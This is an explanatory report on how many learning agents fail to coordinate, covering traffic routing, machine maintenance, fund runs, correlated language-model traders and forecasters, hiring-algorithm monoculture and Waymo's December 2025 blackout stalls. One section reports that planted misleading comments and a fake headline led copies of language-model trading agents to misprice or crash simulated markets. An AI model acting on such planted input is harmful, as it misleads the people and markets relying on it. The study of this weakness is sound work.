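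In one of their examples, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink. The guests at each corner can reach their own butler and the two next to it. Each group of guests earns 2 points if it can get both food and drink, 1 if it can get only drink, and 0 if it can't get a drink. If all four butlers share a policy, they do best when each holds drink with probability 0.59, which earns 1.66 points per group. No butler can raise this score by changing only its own policy. But every group earns 2 if the butlers use just two policies, with one pair of opposite butlers always holding food and the other pair always holding drink.

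To see how common this is, the researchers generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. The best shared policy they found randomised between actions in 36 to 60 per cent of the games with random payoffs, so small joint changes could have improved it in those games. In games that reward matching, the best shared policy they found never randomised.

Training often stopped at a poor shared policy when a better one existed. A single run found the best known policy up to 93 per cent of the time in small random games, but as little as 24 per cent of the time in larger ones and in matching games. The best of ten runs from different starting points found it at least 87 per cent of the time.

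### Learning separately or together

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent has its own policy, learns from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. That environment changes as the others learn. In the warehouse, the new plan is worth −40 to a robot whose partner never uses it and 10 to one whose partner always does. A robot's estimate last week of the plan's value may therefore have the wrong sign today, even though the building and the reward haven't changed. Its partner's random trials also look like noise to the robot.

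Agents that share parameters all use one neural network and pool their experience, which usually speeds up learning. Developers often add each agent's ID number to the input so that the single network can learn different roles.

Centralised training uses information that the agents won't have later. In a common version, a second network called a critic takes all the agents' observations as input and estimates how well the team will do. Each agent's policy uses only that agent's own observations, so the agents don't need the critic after training.

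A developer can go further and train one controller that chooses every agent's action. With only one learner, the environment stops shifting, but the number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten vehicles with two routes each have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Garrido-Merchán adds that finding the best joint result doesn't determine which of several equally good combinations each agent will choose once it acts alone. If "both left" and "both right" are equally good, one agent may go left while the other goes right, and they collide.

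Bhustali and colleagues ran each of nine algorithms 30 times on the Climb Game. The two that chose both actions as a pair consistently found the reward of 11. Most of the algorithms that updated each agent separately, but used a critic with full information, settled on 7. An algorithm whose agents had full information even when acting, but chose their actions separately, also settled on 7, so sharing information was not enough to find the best pair.

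### Ten vehicles and a shorter road

In traffic simulations, the difficulty appears quickly as learners are added. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 drivers who choose every day between two roads that merge. Traffic on the shorter road has to give way to traffic on the longer one. It is an equilibrium for everyone to take the shorter road, with an average trip of 53.1 seconds, but it is also an equilibrium for everyone to take the longer one, with an average trip of 65.9 seconds.

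When a single self-driving vehicle replaced one of the drivers, every algorithm tested soon found the best road. When ten vehicles learned at once, five of seven algorithms were still choosing almost at random after thousands of simulated days. Vehicles on the shorter road then kept having to give way, so the average trip for all traffic took 67 to 72 seconds, worse than if everyone had taken the longer road. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five learners.

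The two algorithms that succeeded brought the average to 54.0 and 57.4 seconds. But when all the drivers started on the longer road, the vehicles trained by these algorithms learned to stay there too, and the average remained at 65.9 seconds. Training had preserved a person-by-person optimum. Another test started on the shorter road and let the human drivers change their routes too. Traffic drifted towards the worse equilibrium, and the average rose to 70 and 72 seconds.

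Later that year, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tried to fix how the vehicles learn. They again used 22 vehicles and two roads, with ten learners and twelve human drivers who always took the shorter road. The only equilibrium was for the learners to take it too, which was also best for traffic as a whole. Learners that minimised only their own travel time failed to find this equilibrium, even though the vehicles had no conflict of interest.

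The researchers then added a marginal-cost term, a penalty for the delay that each vehicle causes others. They calculated each vehicle's penalty by rerunning the simulation without it and comparing everyone else's travel times. The table gives average travel times in seconds after training with the version of the penalty that covers delays to all drivers.

| Algorithm | Learners, selfish reward | Humans, selfish reward | Learners, with penalty | Humans, with penalty |
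|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, choosing by past averages (UCB) | 65.7 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 51.2 |
| Independent deep Q-learning | 64.1 | 70.3 | 59.2 | 51.7 |
| Centralised critic (MAPPO) | 62.0 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 51.1 |

On congested roads, such a penalty normally corrects an inefficient equilibrium. Here the equilibrium was already the best result, and the researchers checked all 1,024 combinations of routes to confirm that the penalty didn't change it. The penalty must therefore have helped the vehicles learn. It favored the same road as their own travel times did, and it gave each vehicle a clearer signal about its own effect. The altruistic vehicles in the Csömör simulation had no such signal.

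The size of the penalty may also have mattered. The researchers multiplied it by 200, which made the rewards much larger, and they don't report testing selfish rewards of a similar size. In a simulation of the French town of Saint-Arnoult, they used a much smaller multiplier, and the penalty reduced the combined travel time of 111 drivers by 5 seconds, from 27,494 to 27,489. The variation between runs with selfish rewards was about three times as large.

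### Trained fleets against a simple rule

*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for learned routing, compared four algorithms on three real road networks with 222 to 1,035 simulated drivers. Human drivers first settled into their routes over 200 days. Self-driving vehicles then replaced 40 per cent of them and trained for 6,000 simulated days. Two of the algorithms trained each vehicle independently with a selfish reward, and two used centralised training with a reward for the whole fleet.

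The benchmark also includes two methods without training. In one, each vehicle chooses its route at random, and in the other, each takes the route that would be fastest on empty roads. The table shows average travel times in minutes, with the best of three runs for the learned policies.

| Who chose the routes | Saint-Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, before the change | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
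| Vehicles with the best learned policy | 3.12 | 2.92 | 4.55 |
| Vehicles using the empty-road rule | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| Vehicles choosing at random | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |

QMIX, which splits an estimate of the team's value into a part for each agent, was the only algorithm to beat the human average. It did so only in Saint-Arnoult, the smallest case, in two runs out of three. Several other algorithms did hardly better than random choice, and in Provins QMIX did worse than random choice.

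The human figures are averages over all drivers, including those whose vehicles never became self-driving, so the two groups may have had trips of different lengths. The last three rows make a fairer comparison because they describe the same vehicles. In all three places, the best learned policy did worse than the empty-road rule, which ignores other traffic, even though that rule was available to the algorithms from the start. Congestion alone can't explain this, since vehicles using the rule shared the same limited roads.

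The benchmark covers only four learning methods, so these results don't rule out better ones. But even when Akman and colleagues replaced every driver in Saint-Arnoult with a learning vehicle, no algorithm beat the empty-road rule.

### Four components and too many repairers

Measuring how much a team loses through poor coordination requires knowing the best possible result, which is rarely practical to compute. Bhustali and colleagues chose a maintenance problem small enough to make that computation practical. A machine has four components that wear out, and a separate agent looks after each one. At every step, each agent can do nothing, inspect its component or repair it. The agents share the total cost of inspections, repairs and the risk of breakdown.

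The researchers varied how many components the machine needs to run and compared the learned policies with a near-optimal central plan. In the table, lower costs are better. The third column gives the best result from any algorithm whose agents acted only on information about their own components.

| Working components needed | Cost of central plan | Lowest cost with separate agents | Extra cost (%) |
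|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 747.5 | 746.6 | about 0 |
| 3 | 303.9 | 309.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 138.6 | 144.3 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 50.4 | 53.6 | 6.3 |

The extra cost, averaged over the algorithms, was 0.3 per cent when the machine needed all four components and 10.3 per cent when it needed only one. When all four are needed, an agent should repair its own component whatever the others do, but when one is enough, the value of a repair depends on whether another agent is already keeping the machine running.

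A smaller version of the problem shows how both agents can end up doing the same job. Suppose two components have failed, the machine needs only one, a repair costs 10 and a breakdown costs 100. The best plan is for one agent to repair, at a total cost of 10. But suppose each agent chooses without knowing what the other will do, and assumes the other repairs half the time. Repairing then costs the team 15 on average, and doing nothing costs 55. Both agents therefore repair, and the team pays 20.

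Bhustali and colleagues prove that this happens with a method that represents the team's value as a sum of the agents' separate contributions. Such a sum can't represent that a second repair is worth nothing after the first. Either agent could save 10 by leaving the repair to the other, so these agents are not even at a person-by-person optimum, unlike the warehouse robots with their old plan.

In the full problem, the best plan for a machine that needs only one of its four components to work is to maintain the two that are cheap to repair and let the other two fail. Most learned policies also let the expensive components fail, but they coordinated maintenance of the cheap ones less well. The agents shared parameters, but each received its own number as input, so they could take different roles.

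Part of the extra cost comes from the agents' limited information, which would constrain even a perfect team. But better information alone didn't close the gap, since an algorithm whose agents could see the condition of all four components but chose their actions separately still lost about 6.8 per cent in the one-component case. Even so, the best learned policy cost 24 per cent less than the best fixed rule for inspections and repairs.

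### Investors who all leave a sound fund

A learning rule can also drive a whole group to an action that is bad for each member. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could either redeem their share early or stay. An investor who redeems receives 1. To pay out that amount, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, which leaves less for those who stay. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

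2θ · (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments.

If θ is below 0.5, redeeming is always better. If it is above about 0.76, staying is better even if all the other active investors redeem. In between, "everyone stays" and "everyone redeems" are both equilibria, but everyone earns more if they all stay.

The researchers first used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each investor keeps an estimate of what each action pays at each level of θ. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, then moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. These investors learned to redeem when θ was below about 0.56 and stay invested when it was above. They therefore settled on the worse equilibrium only when θ was between 0.5 and about 0.56.

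The researchers then added default risk. With probability θ, the fund paid its investors as if θ were 1, and otherwise it paid nothing. The average payoffs were unchanged, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave as before. But the Q-learning investors drifted towards redeeming at almost every θ below 1, including values where staying was the better choice whatever the others did.

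The cause is the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. When θ = 0.9 and everyone stays, staying pays 1.8 on average, but each default cuts an investor's estimate of that payoff by a tenth. If enough defaults come close together, the estimate falls below 1 and the investor starts to redeem. The investor then receives a certain payoff of 1 and hardly ever learns what staying would have paid. Investors correct an estimate that is too high because they keep acting on it, but they may never correct one that is too low, especially as they make fewer random trials over the course of training.

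Each investor who redeems also makes the rest more likely to make the same mistake. If everyone stays, an accurate estimate of what staying pays falls from 1.8 to below 1 only after six defaults in a row. If the 29 others redeem, staying pays only 1.18 on average, and two defaults are enough.

A summary of the work, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), describes the result as a "lose-lose" equilibrium. At θ = 0.9 it isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the only investor to stay would earn 1.18 on average instead of 1. The investors settle on it because of how they learn. The hot stove effect could also mislead an investor learning alone, but the paper's test of a single investor didn't include default risk, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage comes from having many learners.

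Investors that ran on a language model, DeepSeek-R1, instead calculated the average payoff from the rules in their prompt, so default risk hardly affected their choices, and they all stayed when θ was high. They had trouble in the middle range, where identical agents with identical prompts formed different expectations about one another, and some redeemed while others stayed. When each agent received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, they all reasoned that investors would redeem below some threshold, and their choices came close to the theoretical prediction.

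Anand and colleagues attribute the contrast to the two kinds of AI, but the agents also had different information. The language model was given the payoff formula, whereas the Q-learning investors had to learn the payoffs from their losses.

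## Markets: correlated trading and shared hiring algorithms

The Q-learning investors who left a sound fund all made the same mistake because they had all learned from the same defaults. A market works best when traders make different mistakes. If some overvalue a share and others undervalue it, their errors partly cancel, and the price can be more accurate than any single trader's estimate.

### Why shared errors don't cancel

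Suppose N agents each estimate the value of a share. Each agent's error averages zero and has variance s², and the errors of any two agents have correlation r. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of rs², so the result is

[Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²]/N² = (1 − r)s²/N + rs².

Adding agents shrinks (1 − r)s²/N towards zero but has no effect on rs². If each agent is typically wrong by $10, the average of 100 independent agents is typically wrong by $1. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average is typically wrong by about $5, and using a million agents would barely reduce that error.

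The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents whose average would be equally accurate. M independent agents have an average error with variance s²/M. Setting this equal to the variance above gives

M = N/(1 + (N − 1)r),

which never exceeds 1/r. With a correlation of 0.25, no fleet is worth more than four independent agents. The denominator is the same factor that raised the variance of attendance when language models played the minority game.

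Both formulas cover only errors that vary from case to case. If every agent always values shares $10 too high, their average valuation is also $10 too high, however many agents there are.

### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

In a prediction market, traders bet on the answer to a question, and the price serves as a forecast. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, examined what happens when the traders are copies of a language model. They gave four small models questions with one right and one wrong answer and recorded which ones each copy got wrong. The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.679. Ten such copies are worth

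10/(1 + 9 × 0.679) = 1.41

independent forecasters. Between different models the correlation was 0.396, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2.

The figure of 1.4 comes from the formula, so it isn't evidence that the formula describes real markets. A better test is whether a market of copies is more accurate than a single copy. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B answered 70.2 per cent of the questions correctly. Markets of five to 40 copies answered between 66.0 and 69.6 per cent correctly, and accuracy did not improve with size. If ten agents that are each right 70 per cent of the time made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 90 per cent of the time. Correlation may not explain the whole shortfall, because the agents bet according to their stated confidence and were overconfident.

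Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers people prefer. They compared versions of the same model from before and after this step. In a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 67.9 to 78.1 per cent, but the correlation between copies also rose, from 0.47 to 0.75. As a result, ten copies were equivalent to 1.3 independent forecasters, down from 1.9 before the training.

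The exact correlations may not hold for other questions or models. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, on which models are especially likely to make the same mistakes, and most of the models were small.

### Traders that agree more as they improve

Trading agents, too, may become more alike as they become more capable. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied recent price movements, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. Any sensible trader buys when the price is too low, so agreement about that is not a problem. The researchers therefore removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained and compared what remained.

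These remainders were more strongly correlated between capable models than between weak ones. Sharing a developer had no clear effect on the correlation, so buying models from several companies may bring less variety than it seems to. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models would still have left at least 0.010, about half.

The link between capability and correlation is plausible but not firmly established. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Random variation in a model's answers also lowers its measured correlation with other models, so capable models may look more alike partly because they answer more consistently.

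Correlated trading can also be useful. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random. The others were copies of one language model and were given the price and a noisy estimate of the true value. The price stayed closer to the true value as copies replaced more of the random traders, because the copies all bought when the price was too low, which pushed it back up. In a market of only copies, the price settled about 1.3 to 2.1 away from the true value, depending on which language model was used.

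The researchers then had every copy read the same eight comments each round. All eight claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told traders to use a lower figure. In markets made up only of copies, the average price error rose to five to seven times its level in a market of random traders. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but with misleading comments the share fell to 68 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

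These comments would have misled a single copy too. They distorted the price so much because every copy was wrong in the same direction and no trader in the simulation was better informed. In a real market, someone who knew the true value could profit by betting against the copies, which would push the price back. The experiment shows how bad a shared error can become without such traders, but not how often real markets would lack them.

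### Agents that herd less than people

In apparent contrast, Hansen and Lee (2025) found in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, that language models herd less than finance professionals. Herding here means only that a trader ignores private information and copies earlier trades. It differs from price collusion, which benefits the agents that take part.

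Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Traders act one at a time, and the price moves after each trade. Each trader sees all earlier trades and receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. In one version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so following the private signal is always best. In the other, the price moves too slowly, and copying earlier traders can be profitable.

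| | Professionals (%) | Language models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the private signal, price fully adjusts | 46 | 61 |
| Followed the private signal, price adjusts slowly | 51 | 97 |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | about 20 | 0 to 9 |

The models resisted herding largely because they gave too little weight to other traders' actions. In about two thirds of their explanations, they valued the asset from the private signal alone. One agent with a bad signal put the value at 30 and bought at 15.52, although the last four trades had all been sales. When the price adjusted slowly, copying would have been profitable in more than a third of decisions, but the models never copied. After the researchers told them when copying was optimal, they did so in 47 per cent of decisions.

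These findings are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues. Hansen and Lee gave every trader a separate signal and chose not to study many traders using the same model. Agents that never look at one another's trades can still trade alike if they read the same news in the same way.

In one of Hansen and Lee's variations, red was the good signal and green the bad one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong trade in every decision. A group of its copies would all have misread their information, even though each copy's information was independent. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not confused by the colours, and all four models in the study are now old.

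### The quant losses of August 2007

Traders can also hurt one another when their models are right, if they hold the same assets and have to sell at the same time. Quantitative hedge funds use statistical models to choose shares. Many buy shares that look cheap and short those that look expensive, borrowing and selling them now to buy them back later. These funds expect to make money whether the overall market rises or falls.

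In the week of 6 August 2007, several of these funds had unprecedented losses. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) proposes that one or more large portfolios were sold off quickly, probably because a lender demanded cash or a firm wanted to cut its risk. Selling the cheap shares pushed their prices down, and buying back the expensive ones pushed theirs up. Every fund with similar positions therefore lost on both sides, and some had to reduce their own positions, which moved prices further.

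Borrowing makes this chain reaction stronger. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and holds $800 million of shares. If the shares fall by 2 per cent, it loses $16 million and has $84 million left. To return to a ratio of eight to one, it must sell $112 million of shares, a seventh of its holdings. Selling is prudent for the fund, but each sale lowers the value of other funds' holdings, and the seller does not bear that loss.

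Khandani and Lo had no list of the funds' positions, so they inferred the events from simulated portfolios. Using transaction data, Khandani and Lo (2011) later dated the main sell-off to Monday 6 August, between the market's opening and one o'clock. They also concluded that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew money starting on 8 August, which left fewer buyers to absorb the sales. Crowded positions may therefore explain only part of the losses.

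Prices partly recovered within days, which suggests the shares had not become less valuable. *Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk* (2016) finds that hedge funds' purchases in the quarter that included August 2007 were unusually similar. The reports it relies on came out almost two months after the losses, so they can't show the sales.

Language-model agents could start a similar chain reaction without borrowing any money. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a crash the size of the one in May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Adding 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall deepened the crash from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. A single fake headline crashed the simulated market in every run with 400 agents, because they all sold their entire holdings at almost the same time.

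Human traders can fall for the same trick. In 2000, a fake press release cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes.

### Ten providers and one kind of risk rule

If similar agents cause joint selling, a wider variety of models might reduce it. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tested this in a simulation of AI agents that manage savings for many clients. The agents trade 20 US shares, whose returns come from records for 1990 to 2022, and their trades move the prices.

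An agent's opinion of a share has three parts: one that all AI models have in common, one specific to its provider and one specific to its client. Let h be the client's part of the variance, c the fraction of the remainder that all providers share, and H the sum of the providers' squared market shares. The correlation between the opinions of two agents in a large population is then

r = (1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H].

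Kohli sets h = 0.4 and takes c = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues. In September 2026 one chatbot provider had 80.5 per cent of worldwide use, which gives a provider concentration H of 0.66. The resulting correlation, r, is 0.49, so millions of clients are equivalent to about two independent investors. Even with a vast number of tiny providers, where H would be zero, they would be equivalent to only 3.5.

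Besides trading on opinions, half of the simulated agents have a rule that sells shares when prices become more volatile, and 30 per cent have one that halves a client's holdings after a 15 per cent loss. These rules run every day for every client. Programs that sold shares after prices fell also contributed to the crash of October 1987, when such programs governed $60 to $90 billion of shares.

Kohli measured joint selling by how far the agents' own trades pushed down the whole market over five days in the worst 1 per cent of cases. When agents managed 5 per cent of the market, the fall was about 1.4 per cent. The table shows how several changes affected the fall.

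| Change | Effect on joint selling (%) |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers in place of one dominant provider | +0.2 |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24 |
| Different settings for different clients' risk rules | −52 |
| A daily limit on the agents' total trading when it becomes heavy | −35 |
| All three changes to the automation | −63 |

Varying the providers changed almost nothing because agents' opinions mostly lead them to sell one company's shares and buy another's. Agents with the same opinions therefore crowd into particular shares without selling the market as a whole, whereas the risk rules make them sell everything at once. With identical opinions and rules, agents that checked their rules daily and traded immediately caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much joint selling as an older kind of automated adviser that reviewed each client monthly, with clients' reviews falling on different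 days.

This result partly reflects how Kohli built the simulation. Its risk rules are separate from the AI models, so changing providers could not have altered them. If real providers supplied their own risk rules, more variety among providers could help. The simulation also leaves out investors who would buy when the agents sold too cheaply, and its agents follow fixed formulas instead of running language models.

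Having several providers limits the damage when one of them fails. A false signal that reached only the dominant provider's clients lowered the simulated market by 1.05 per cent, while the same signal at one of ten equal providers lowered it by 0.19 per cent. When the false signal reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2 or 1.3 per cent, whether it had one dominant provider or ten equal ones.

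### How a better hiring algorithm can lower hiring quality

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision makers on the same or very similar algorithms. People usually fear it because of rare disasters, such as the fake headline that fools every trader. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that it can do harm on perfectly ordinary days, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than anything it replaces. Their model works as follows:

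1. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither knows how much.
2. Each firm either asks its own recruiter to rank the candidates or buys a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate. The two recruiters make independent errors, whereas two firms that buy from the vendor receive the same ranking.
3. Chance decides which firm hires first. It takes the top candidate on its ranking, and the other firm takes the highest candidate still available on its own.

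Suppose there are three candidates, one good and worth 1, the other two worth 0. A recruiter ranks the good candidate first with probability 0.6, and second or third with probability 0.2 each. The vendor's algorithm ranks the good candidate first with probability 0.7, and second or third with probability 0.15 each. Total hiring quality is the chance that one of the firms hires the good candidate.

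If both firms use their recruiters, the firm that hires first finds the good candidate with probability 0.6. If it takes a poor candidate instead, the other firm has two people left to choose from. Its recruiter prefers the good one with probability 0.7, which is 0.6 for ranking the good candidate first, plus half of 0.2 for ranking the good candidate second behind the person who has just been hired. The total is

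0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

If both use the vendor, they hire the top two people on the same list and miss the good candidate only if the algorithm ranked that person last. The total is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

The table shows the chance that a firm hires the good candidate, before it knows who will hire first.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 0.440 | 0.405 |
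| Firm uses the vendor | 0.505 | 0.425 |

Each firm does better buying the vendor's ranking whatever the other firm does, so both buy it. Each then has a 0.425 chance of hiring the good candidate, compared with 0.44 if both had kept their recruiters. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it resembles Braess's shortcut, where a new, faster road left every driver worse off.

The loss occurs because using the same ranking twice adds little. When the algorithm's first choice is wrong, the good candidate is equally likely to be second or third, so the other firm has a 0.5 chance of choosing that candidate. An independent recruiter would have a 0.7 chance. The best arrangement is for one firm to use the vendor's ranking and the other its own recruiter, which brings their total chance of hiring the good candidate to 0.91. But the firm with the recruiter would then have the lower chance, 0.405, and buying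 the ranking too would raise that by 0.02 while lowering the other firm's chance by 0.08.

A much better algorithm would not leave the firms worse off. Let p be the probability that the vendor's algorithm ranks the good candidate first, and suppose it is otherwise equally likely to rank that candidate second or third. If p is below two thirds, a firm whose rival uses the vendor prefers its own recruiter. If p is above 0.76, two firms using the vendor do better than two using recruiters. Both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off than before only when p is between these values.

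Kleinberg and Raghavan's general proof starts at the lower end of this range, where a firm whose rival uses the vendor does equally well with the vendor or with its own recruiter. The firm would do better if its rival used a recruiter, because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave the good candidate behind. Both firms would therefore do better if both used recruiters than if both used the vendor. This remains true when the algorithm is slightly more accurate, even though each firm then strictly prefers the vendor.

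The proof requires that the second firm do better with an independent ranking than with a copy of its rival's ranking when both are equally accurate. This is true in many standard models of ranking errors, but not in all. In one common model, the firm does equally well with either ranking. In another, with 15 candidates, the copy can be better.

Where the loss occurs, it may be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with three firms and four candidates in which hiring quality falls from 0.552 to 0.551 per firm, and another with two firms in which the total falls by about 4 per cent. A firm could hardly notice such a loss from its own results, especially as the algorithm is more accurate than its recruiter.

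### How bad can it get?

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, bound the loss in hiring quality for any number of firms and any mixture of private and shared rankings. In any equilibrium, total hiring quality is at least half of what the best assignment of rankings to firms would achieve, so the price of anarchy is at most 2. In the example with three candidates, it is 0.91/0.85, or about 1.07.

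The proof compares the people hired under the best assignment with those hired at equilibrium, keeping the order of the firms the same.

- Some of the people whom a firm would hire under the best assignment have already gone to earlier firms at equilibrium. If these people make up at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total is at least half as well, because it includes them.
- Otherwise, more than half of the best total belongs to people who are still available when their firm's turn comes. Each firm could switch to the ranking it has under the best assignment and expect to do at least as well as hiring that person. At an equilibrium no firm gains by switching, so the firms must already be getting at least half of the best total.

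The limit can't be lowered. Suppose many firms can choose between two shared rankings, and only two candidates are good. The first ranking always puts the best candidate at the top but lists everyone else in random order. The second puts both good candidates in random positions near the top. If every firm used the second ranking, they would hire both good candidates. But each firm chooses the first because it wants the best candidate for itself, so the second-best candidate, who may be almost as good, usually goes unhired.

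Kleinberg and colleagues find the result reassuring, though an industry that lost nearly half of its possible hiring quality would be in serious trouble. The limit also depends on each source being more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly, however it ranks the others. A systematically biased ranking can fail this test, and in extreme cases the loss then grows in proportion to the number of firms.

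The other condition is that no candidate is worth less than zero. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for candidates who cost a firm more than they produce, and in some of their cases the best total is positive while the equilibrium total is negative. A ratio such as the price of anarchy can't measure that kind of loss.

### One algorithm built from many

Comparing one vendor with several recruiters may be unfair to shared algorithms, because the recruiters together have more information. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that one algorithm could combine all of that information and supply it to every firm. Raghavan also co-wrote the original hiring model.

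In the example, suppose both firms used an algorithm that combined the vendor's ranking with those of both recruiters and gave more weight to the vendor's, which is more accurate. The total would rise to 0.92, slightly above the 0.91 reached when one firm uses the vendor's ranking and the other uses its recruiter's. Sharing an algorithm is therefore not necessarily harmful. The vendor's algorithm did harm because firms that adopted it stopped using their recruiters' judgments.

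Hedden and Raghavan tested the idea in simulations with 1,000 candidates and varying numbers of firms. In one system all firms shared a single noisy estimate of each candidate, in another each firm had its own, and in a third all firms shared the average of those separate estimates. The shared average always gave the best hires. Separate estimates did almost as well, and the single shared estimate did worse. Averaging N independent estimates divides the variance of the error by N, and every firm benefits from this at every hire, whereas a firm with its own estimate relies on that one alone.

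They also doubt that real alternatives to a shared algorithm would be as independent as the models assume. Recruiters share prejudices, such as overrating attractive people, and algorithms from different vendors learn from overlapping data. The more correlated the separate rankings are, the less is lost by replacing them with one.

Whoever builds the combined algorithm would still have to collect every firm's information on every candidate. If one firm gives its applicants a personality test and another reads their social media, the developer would need both for everyone, which may cost more than it is worth. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this may be impractical. Firms may also be unwilling to share information that gives them an advantage. But firms have a reason to look for good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks, which limits how inaccurate it can become before they abandon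 it.

Critics of monoculture also fear that the same people will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs, so the same number of people go without one. Each hire also leaves a smaller pool for the next firm, so the runner-up at one firm may be the top choice at the next. This answers the claim that more people will be unemployed, but if every firm uses the same algorithm, someone it wrongly ranks last could still be rejected everywhere.

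The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared algorithm can fail to learn that it has misjudged someone. If the first few recruiters ignore a candidate, a hiring platform may treat this as a sign of low quality and stop showing that person to anyone. If the candidate was in fact good, nobody finds out, just as the investors who had left the fund stopped learning what it paid.

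In one simulation, 1,000 people chose, one after another, between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picked the option with the better record so far. When everyone saw the same record, an early run of bad luck could lead the whole population to abandon the better option. When the population was split into groups that saw only their own records, someone was more likely to keep trying it, and the combined results identified the better option more often.

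A shared algorithm could avoid the problem by giving an advantage to candidates whose quality is uncertain. But a recruiter who wants the best person today has little reason to use a platform that sends a riskier candidate so that other firms can learn from the result.

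## Robotaxi fleets and the overload of shared support

Firms that use the same hiring algorithm share its mistakes. The cars in a robotaxi fleet also share a group of people who help when a car's software is uncertain about what to do. If too many cars request help at once, they can block traffic even though each request is justified.

Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in San Francisco, calls these people remote assistants. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The assistants don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. A car sends a question, and an assistant replies with advice that the car can accept or reject.

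### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday in December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later. But sometimes a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer.

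In January, Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area. Some signals were dark as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level. Answers took longer, and some cars stood still at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo had been calling cars back to the depot since about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5:55 p.m., it suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

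The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area that day. In over 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion, not dark signals, caused some of these stops. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, but this appears to count stops as cars, since the 829 cars stopped nearly twice each on average.

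As a result, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

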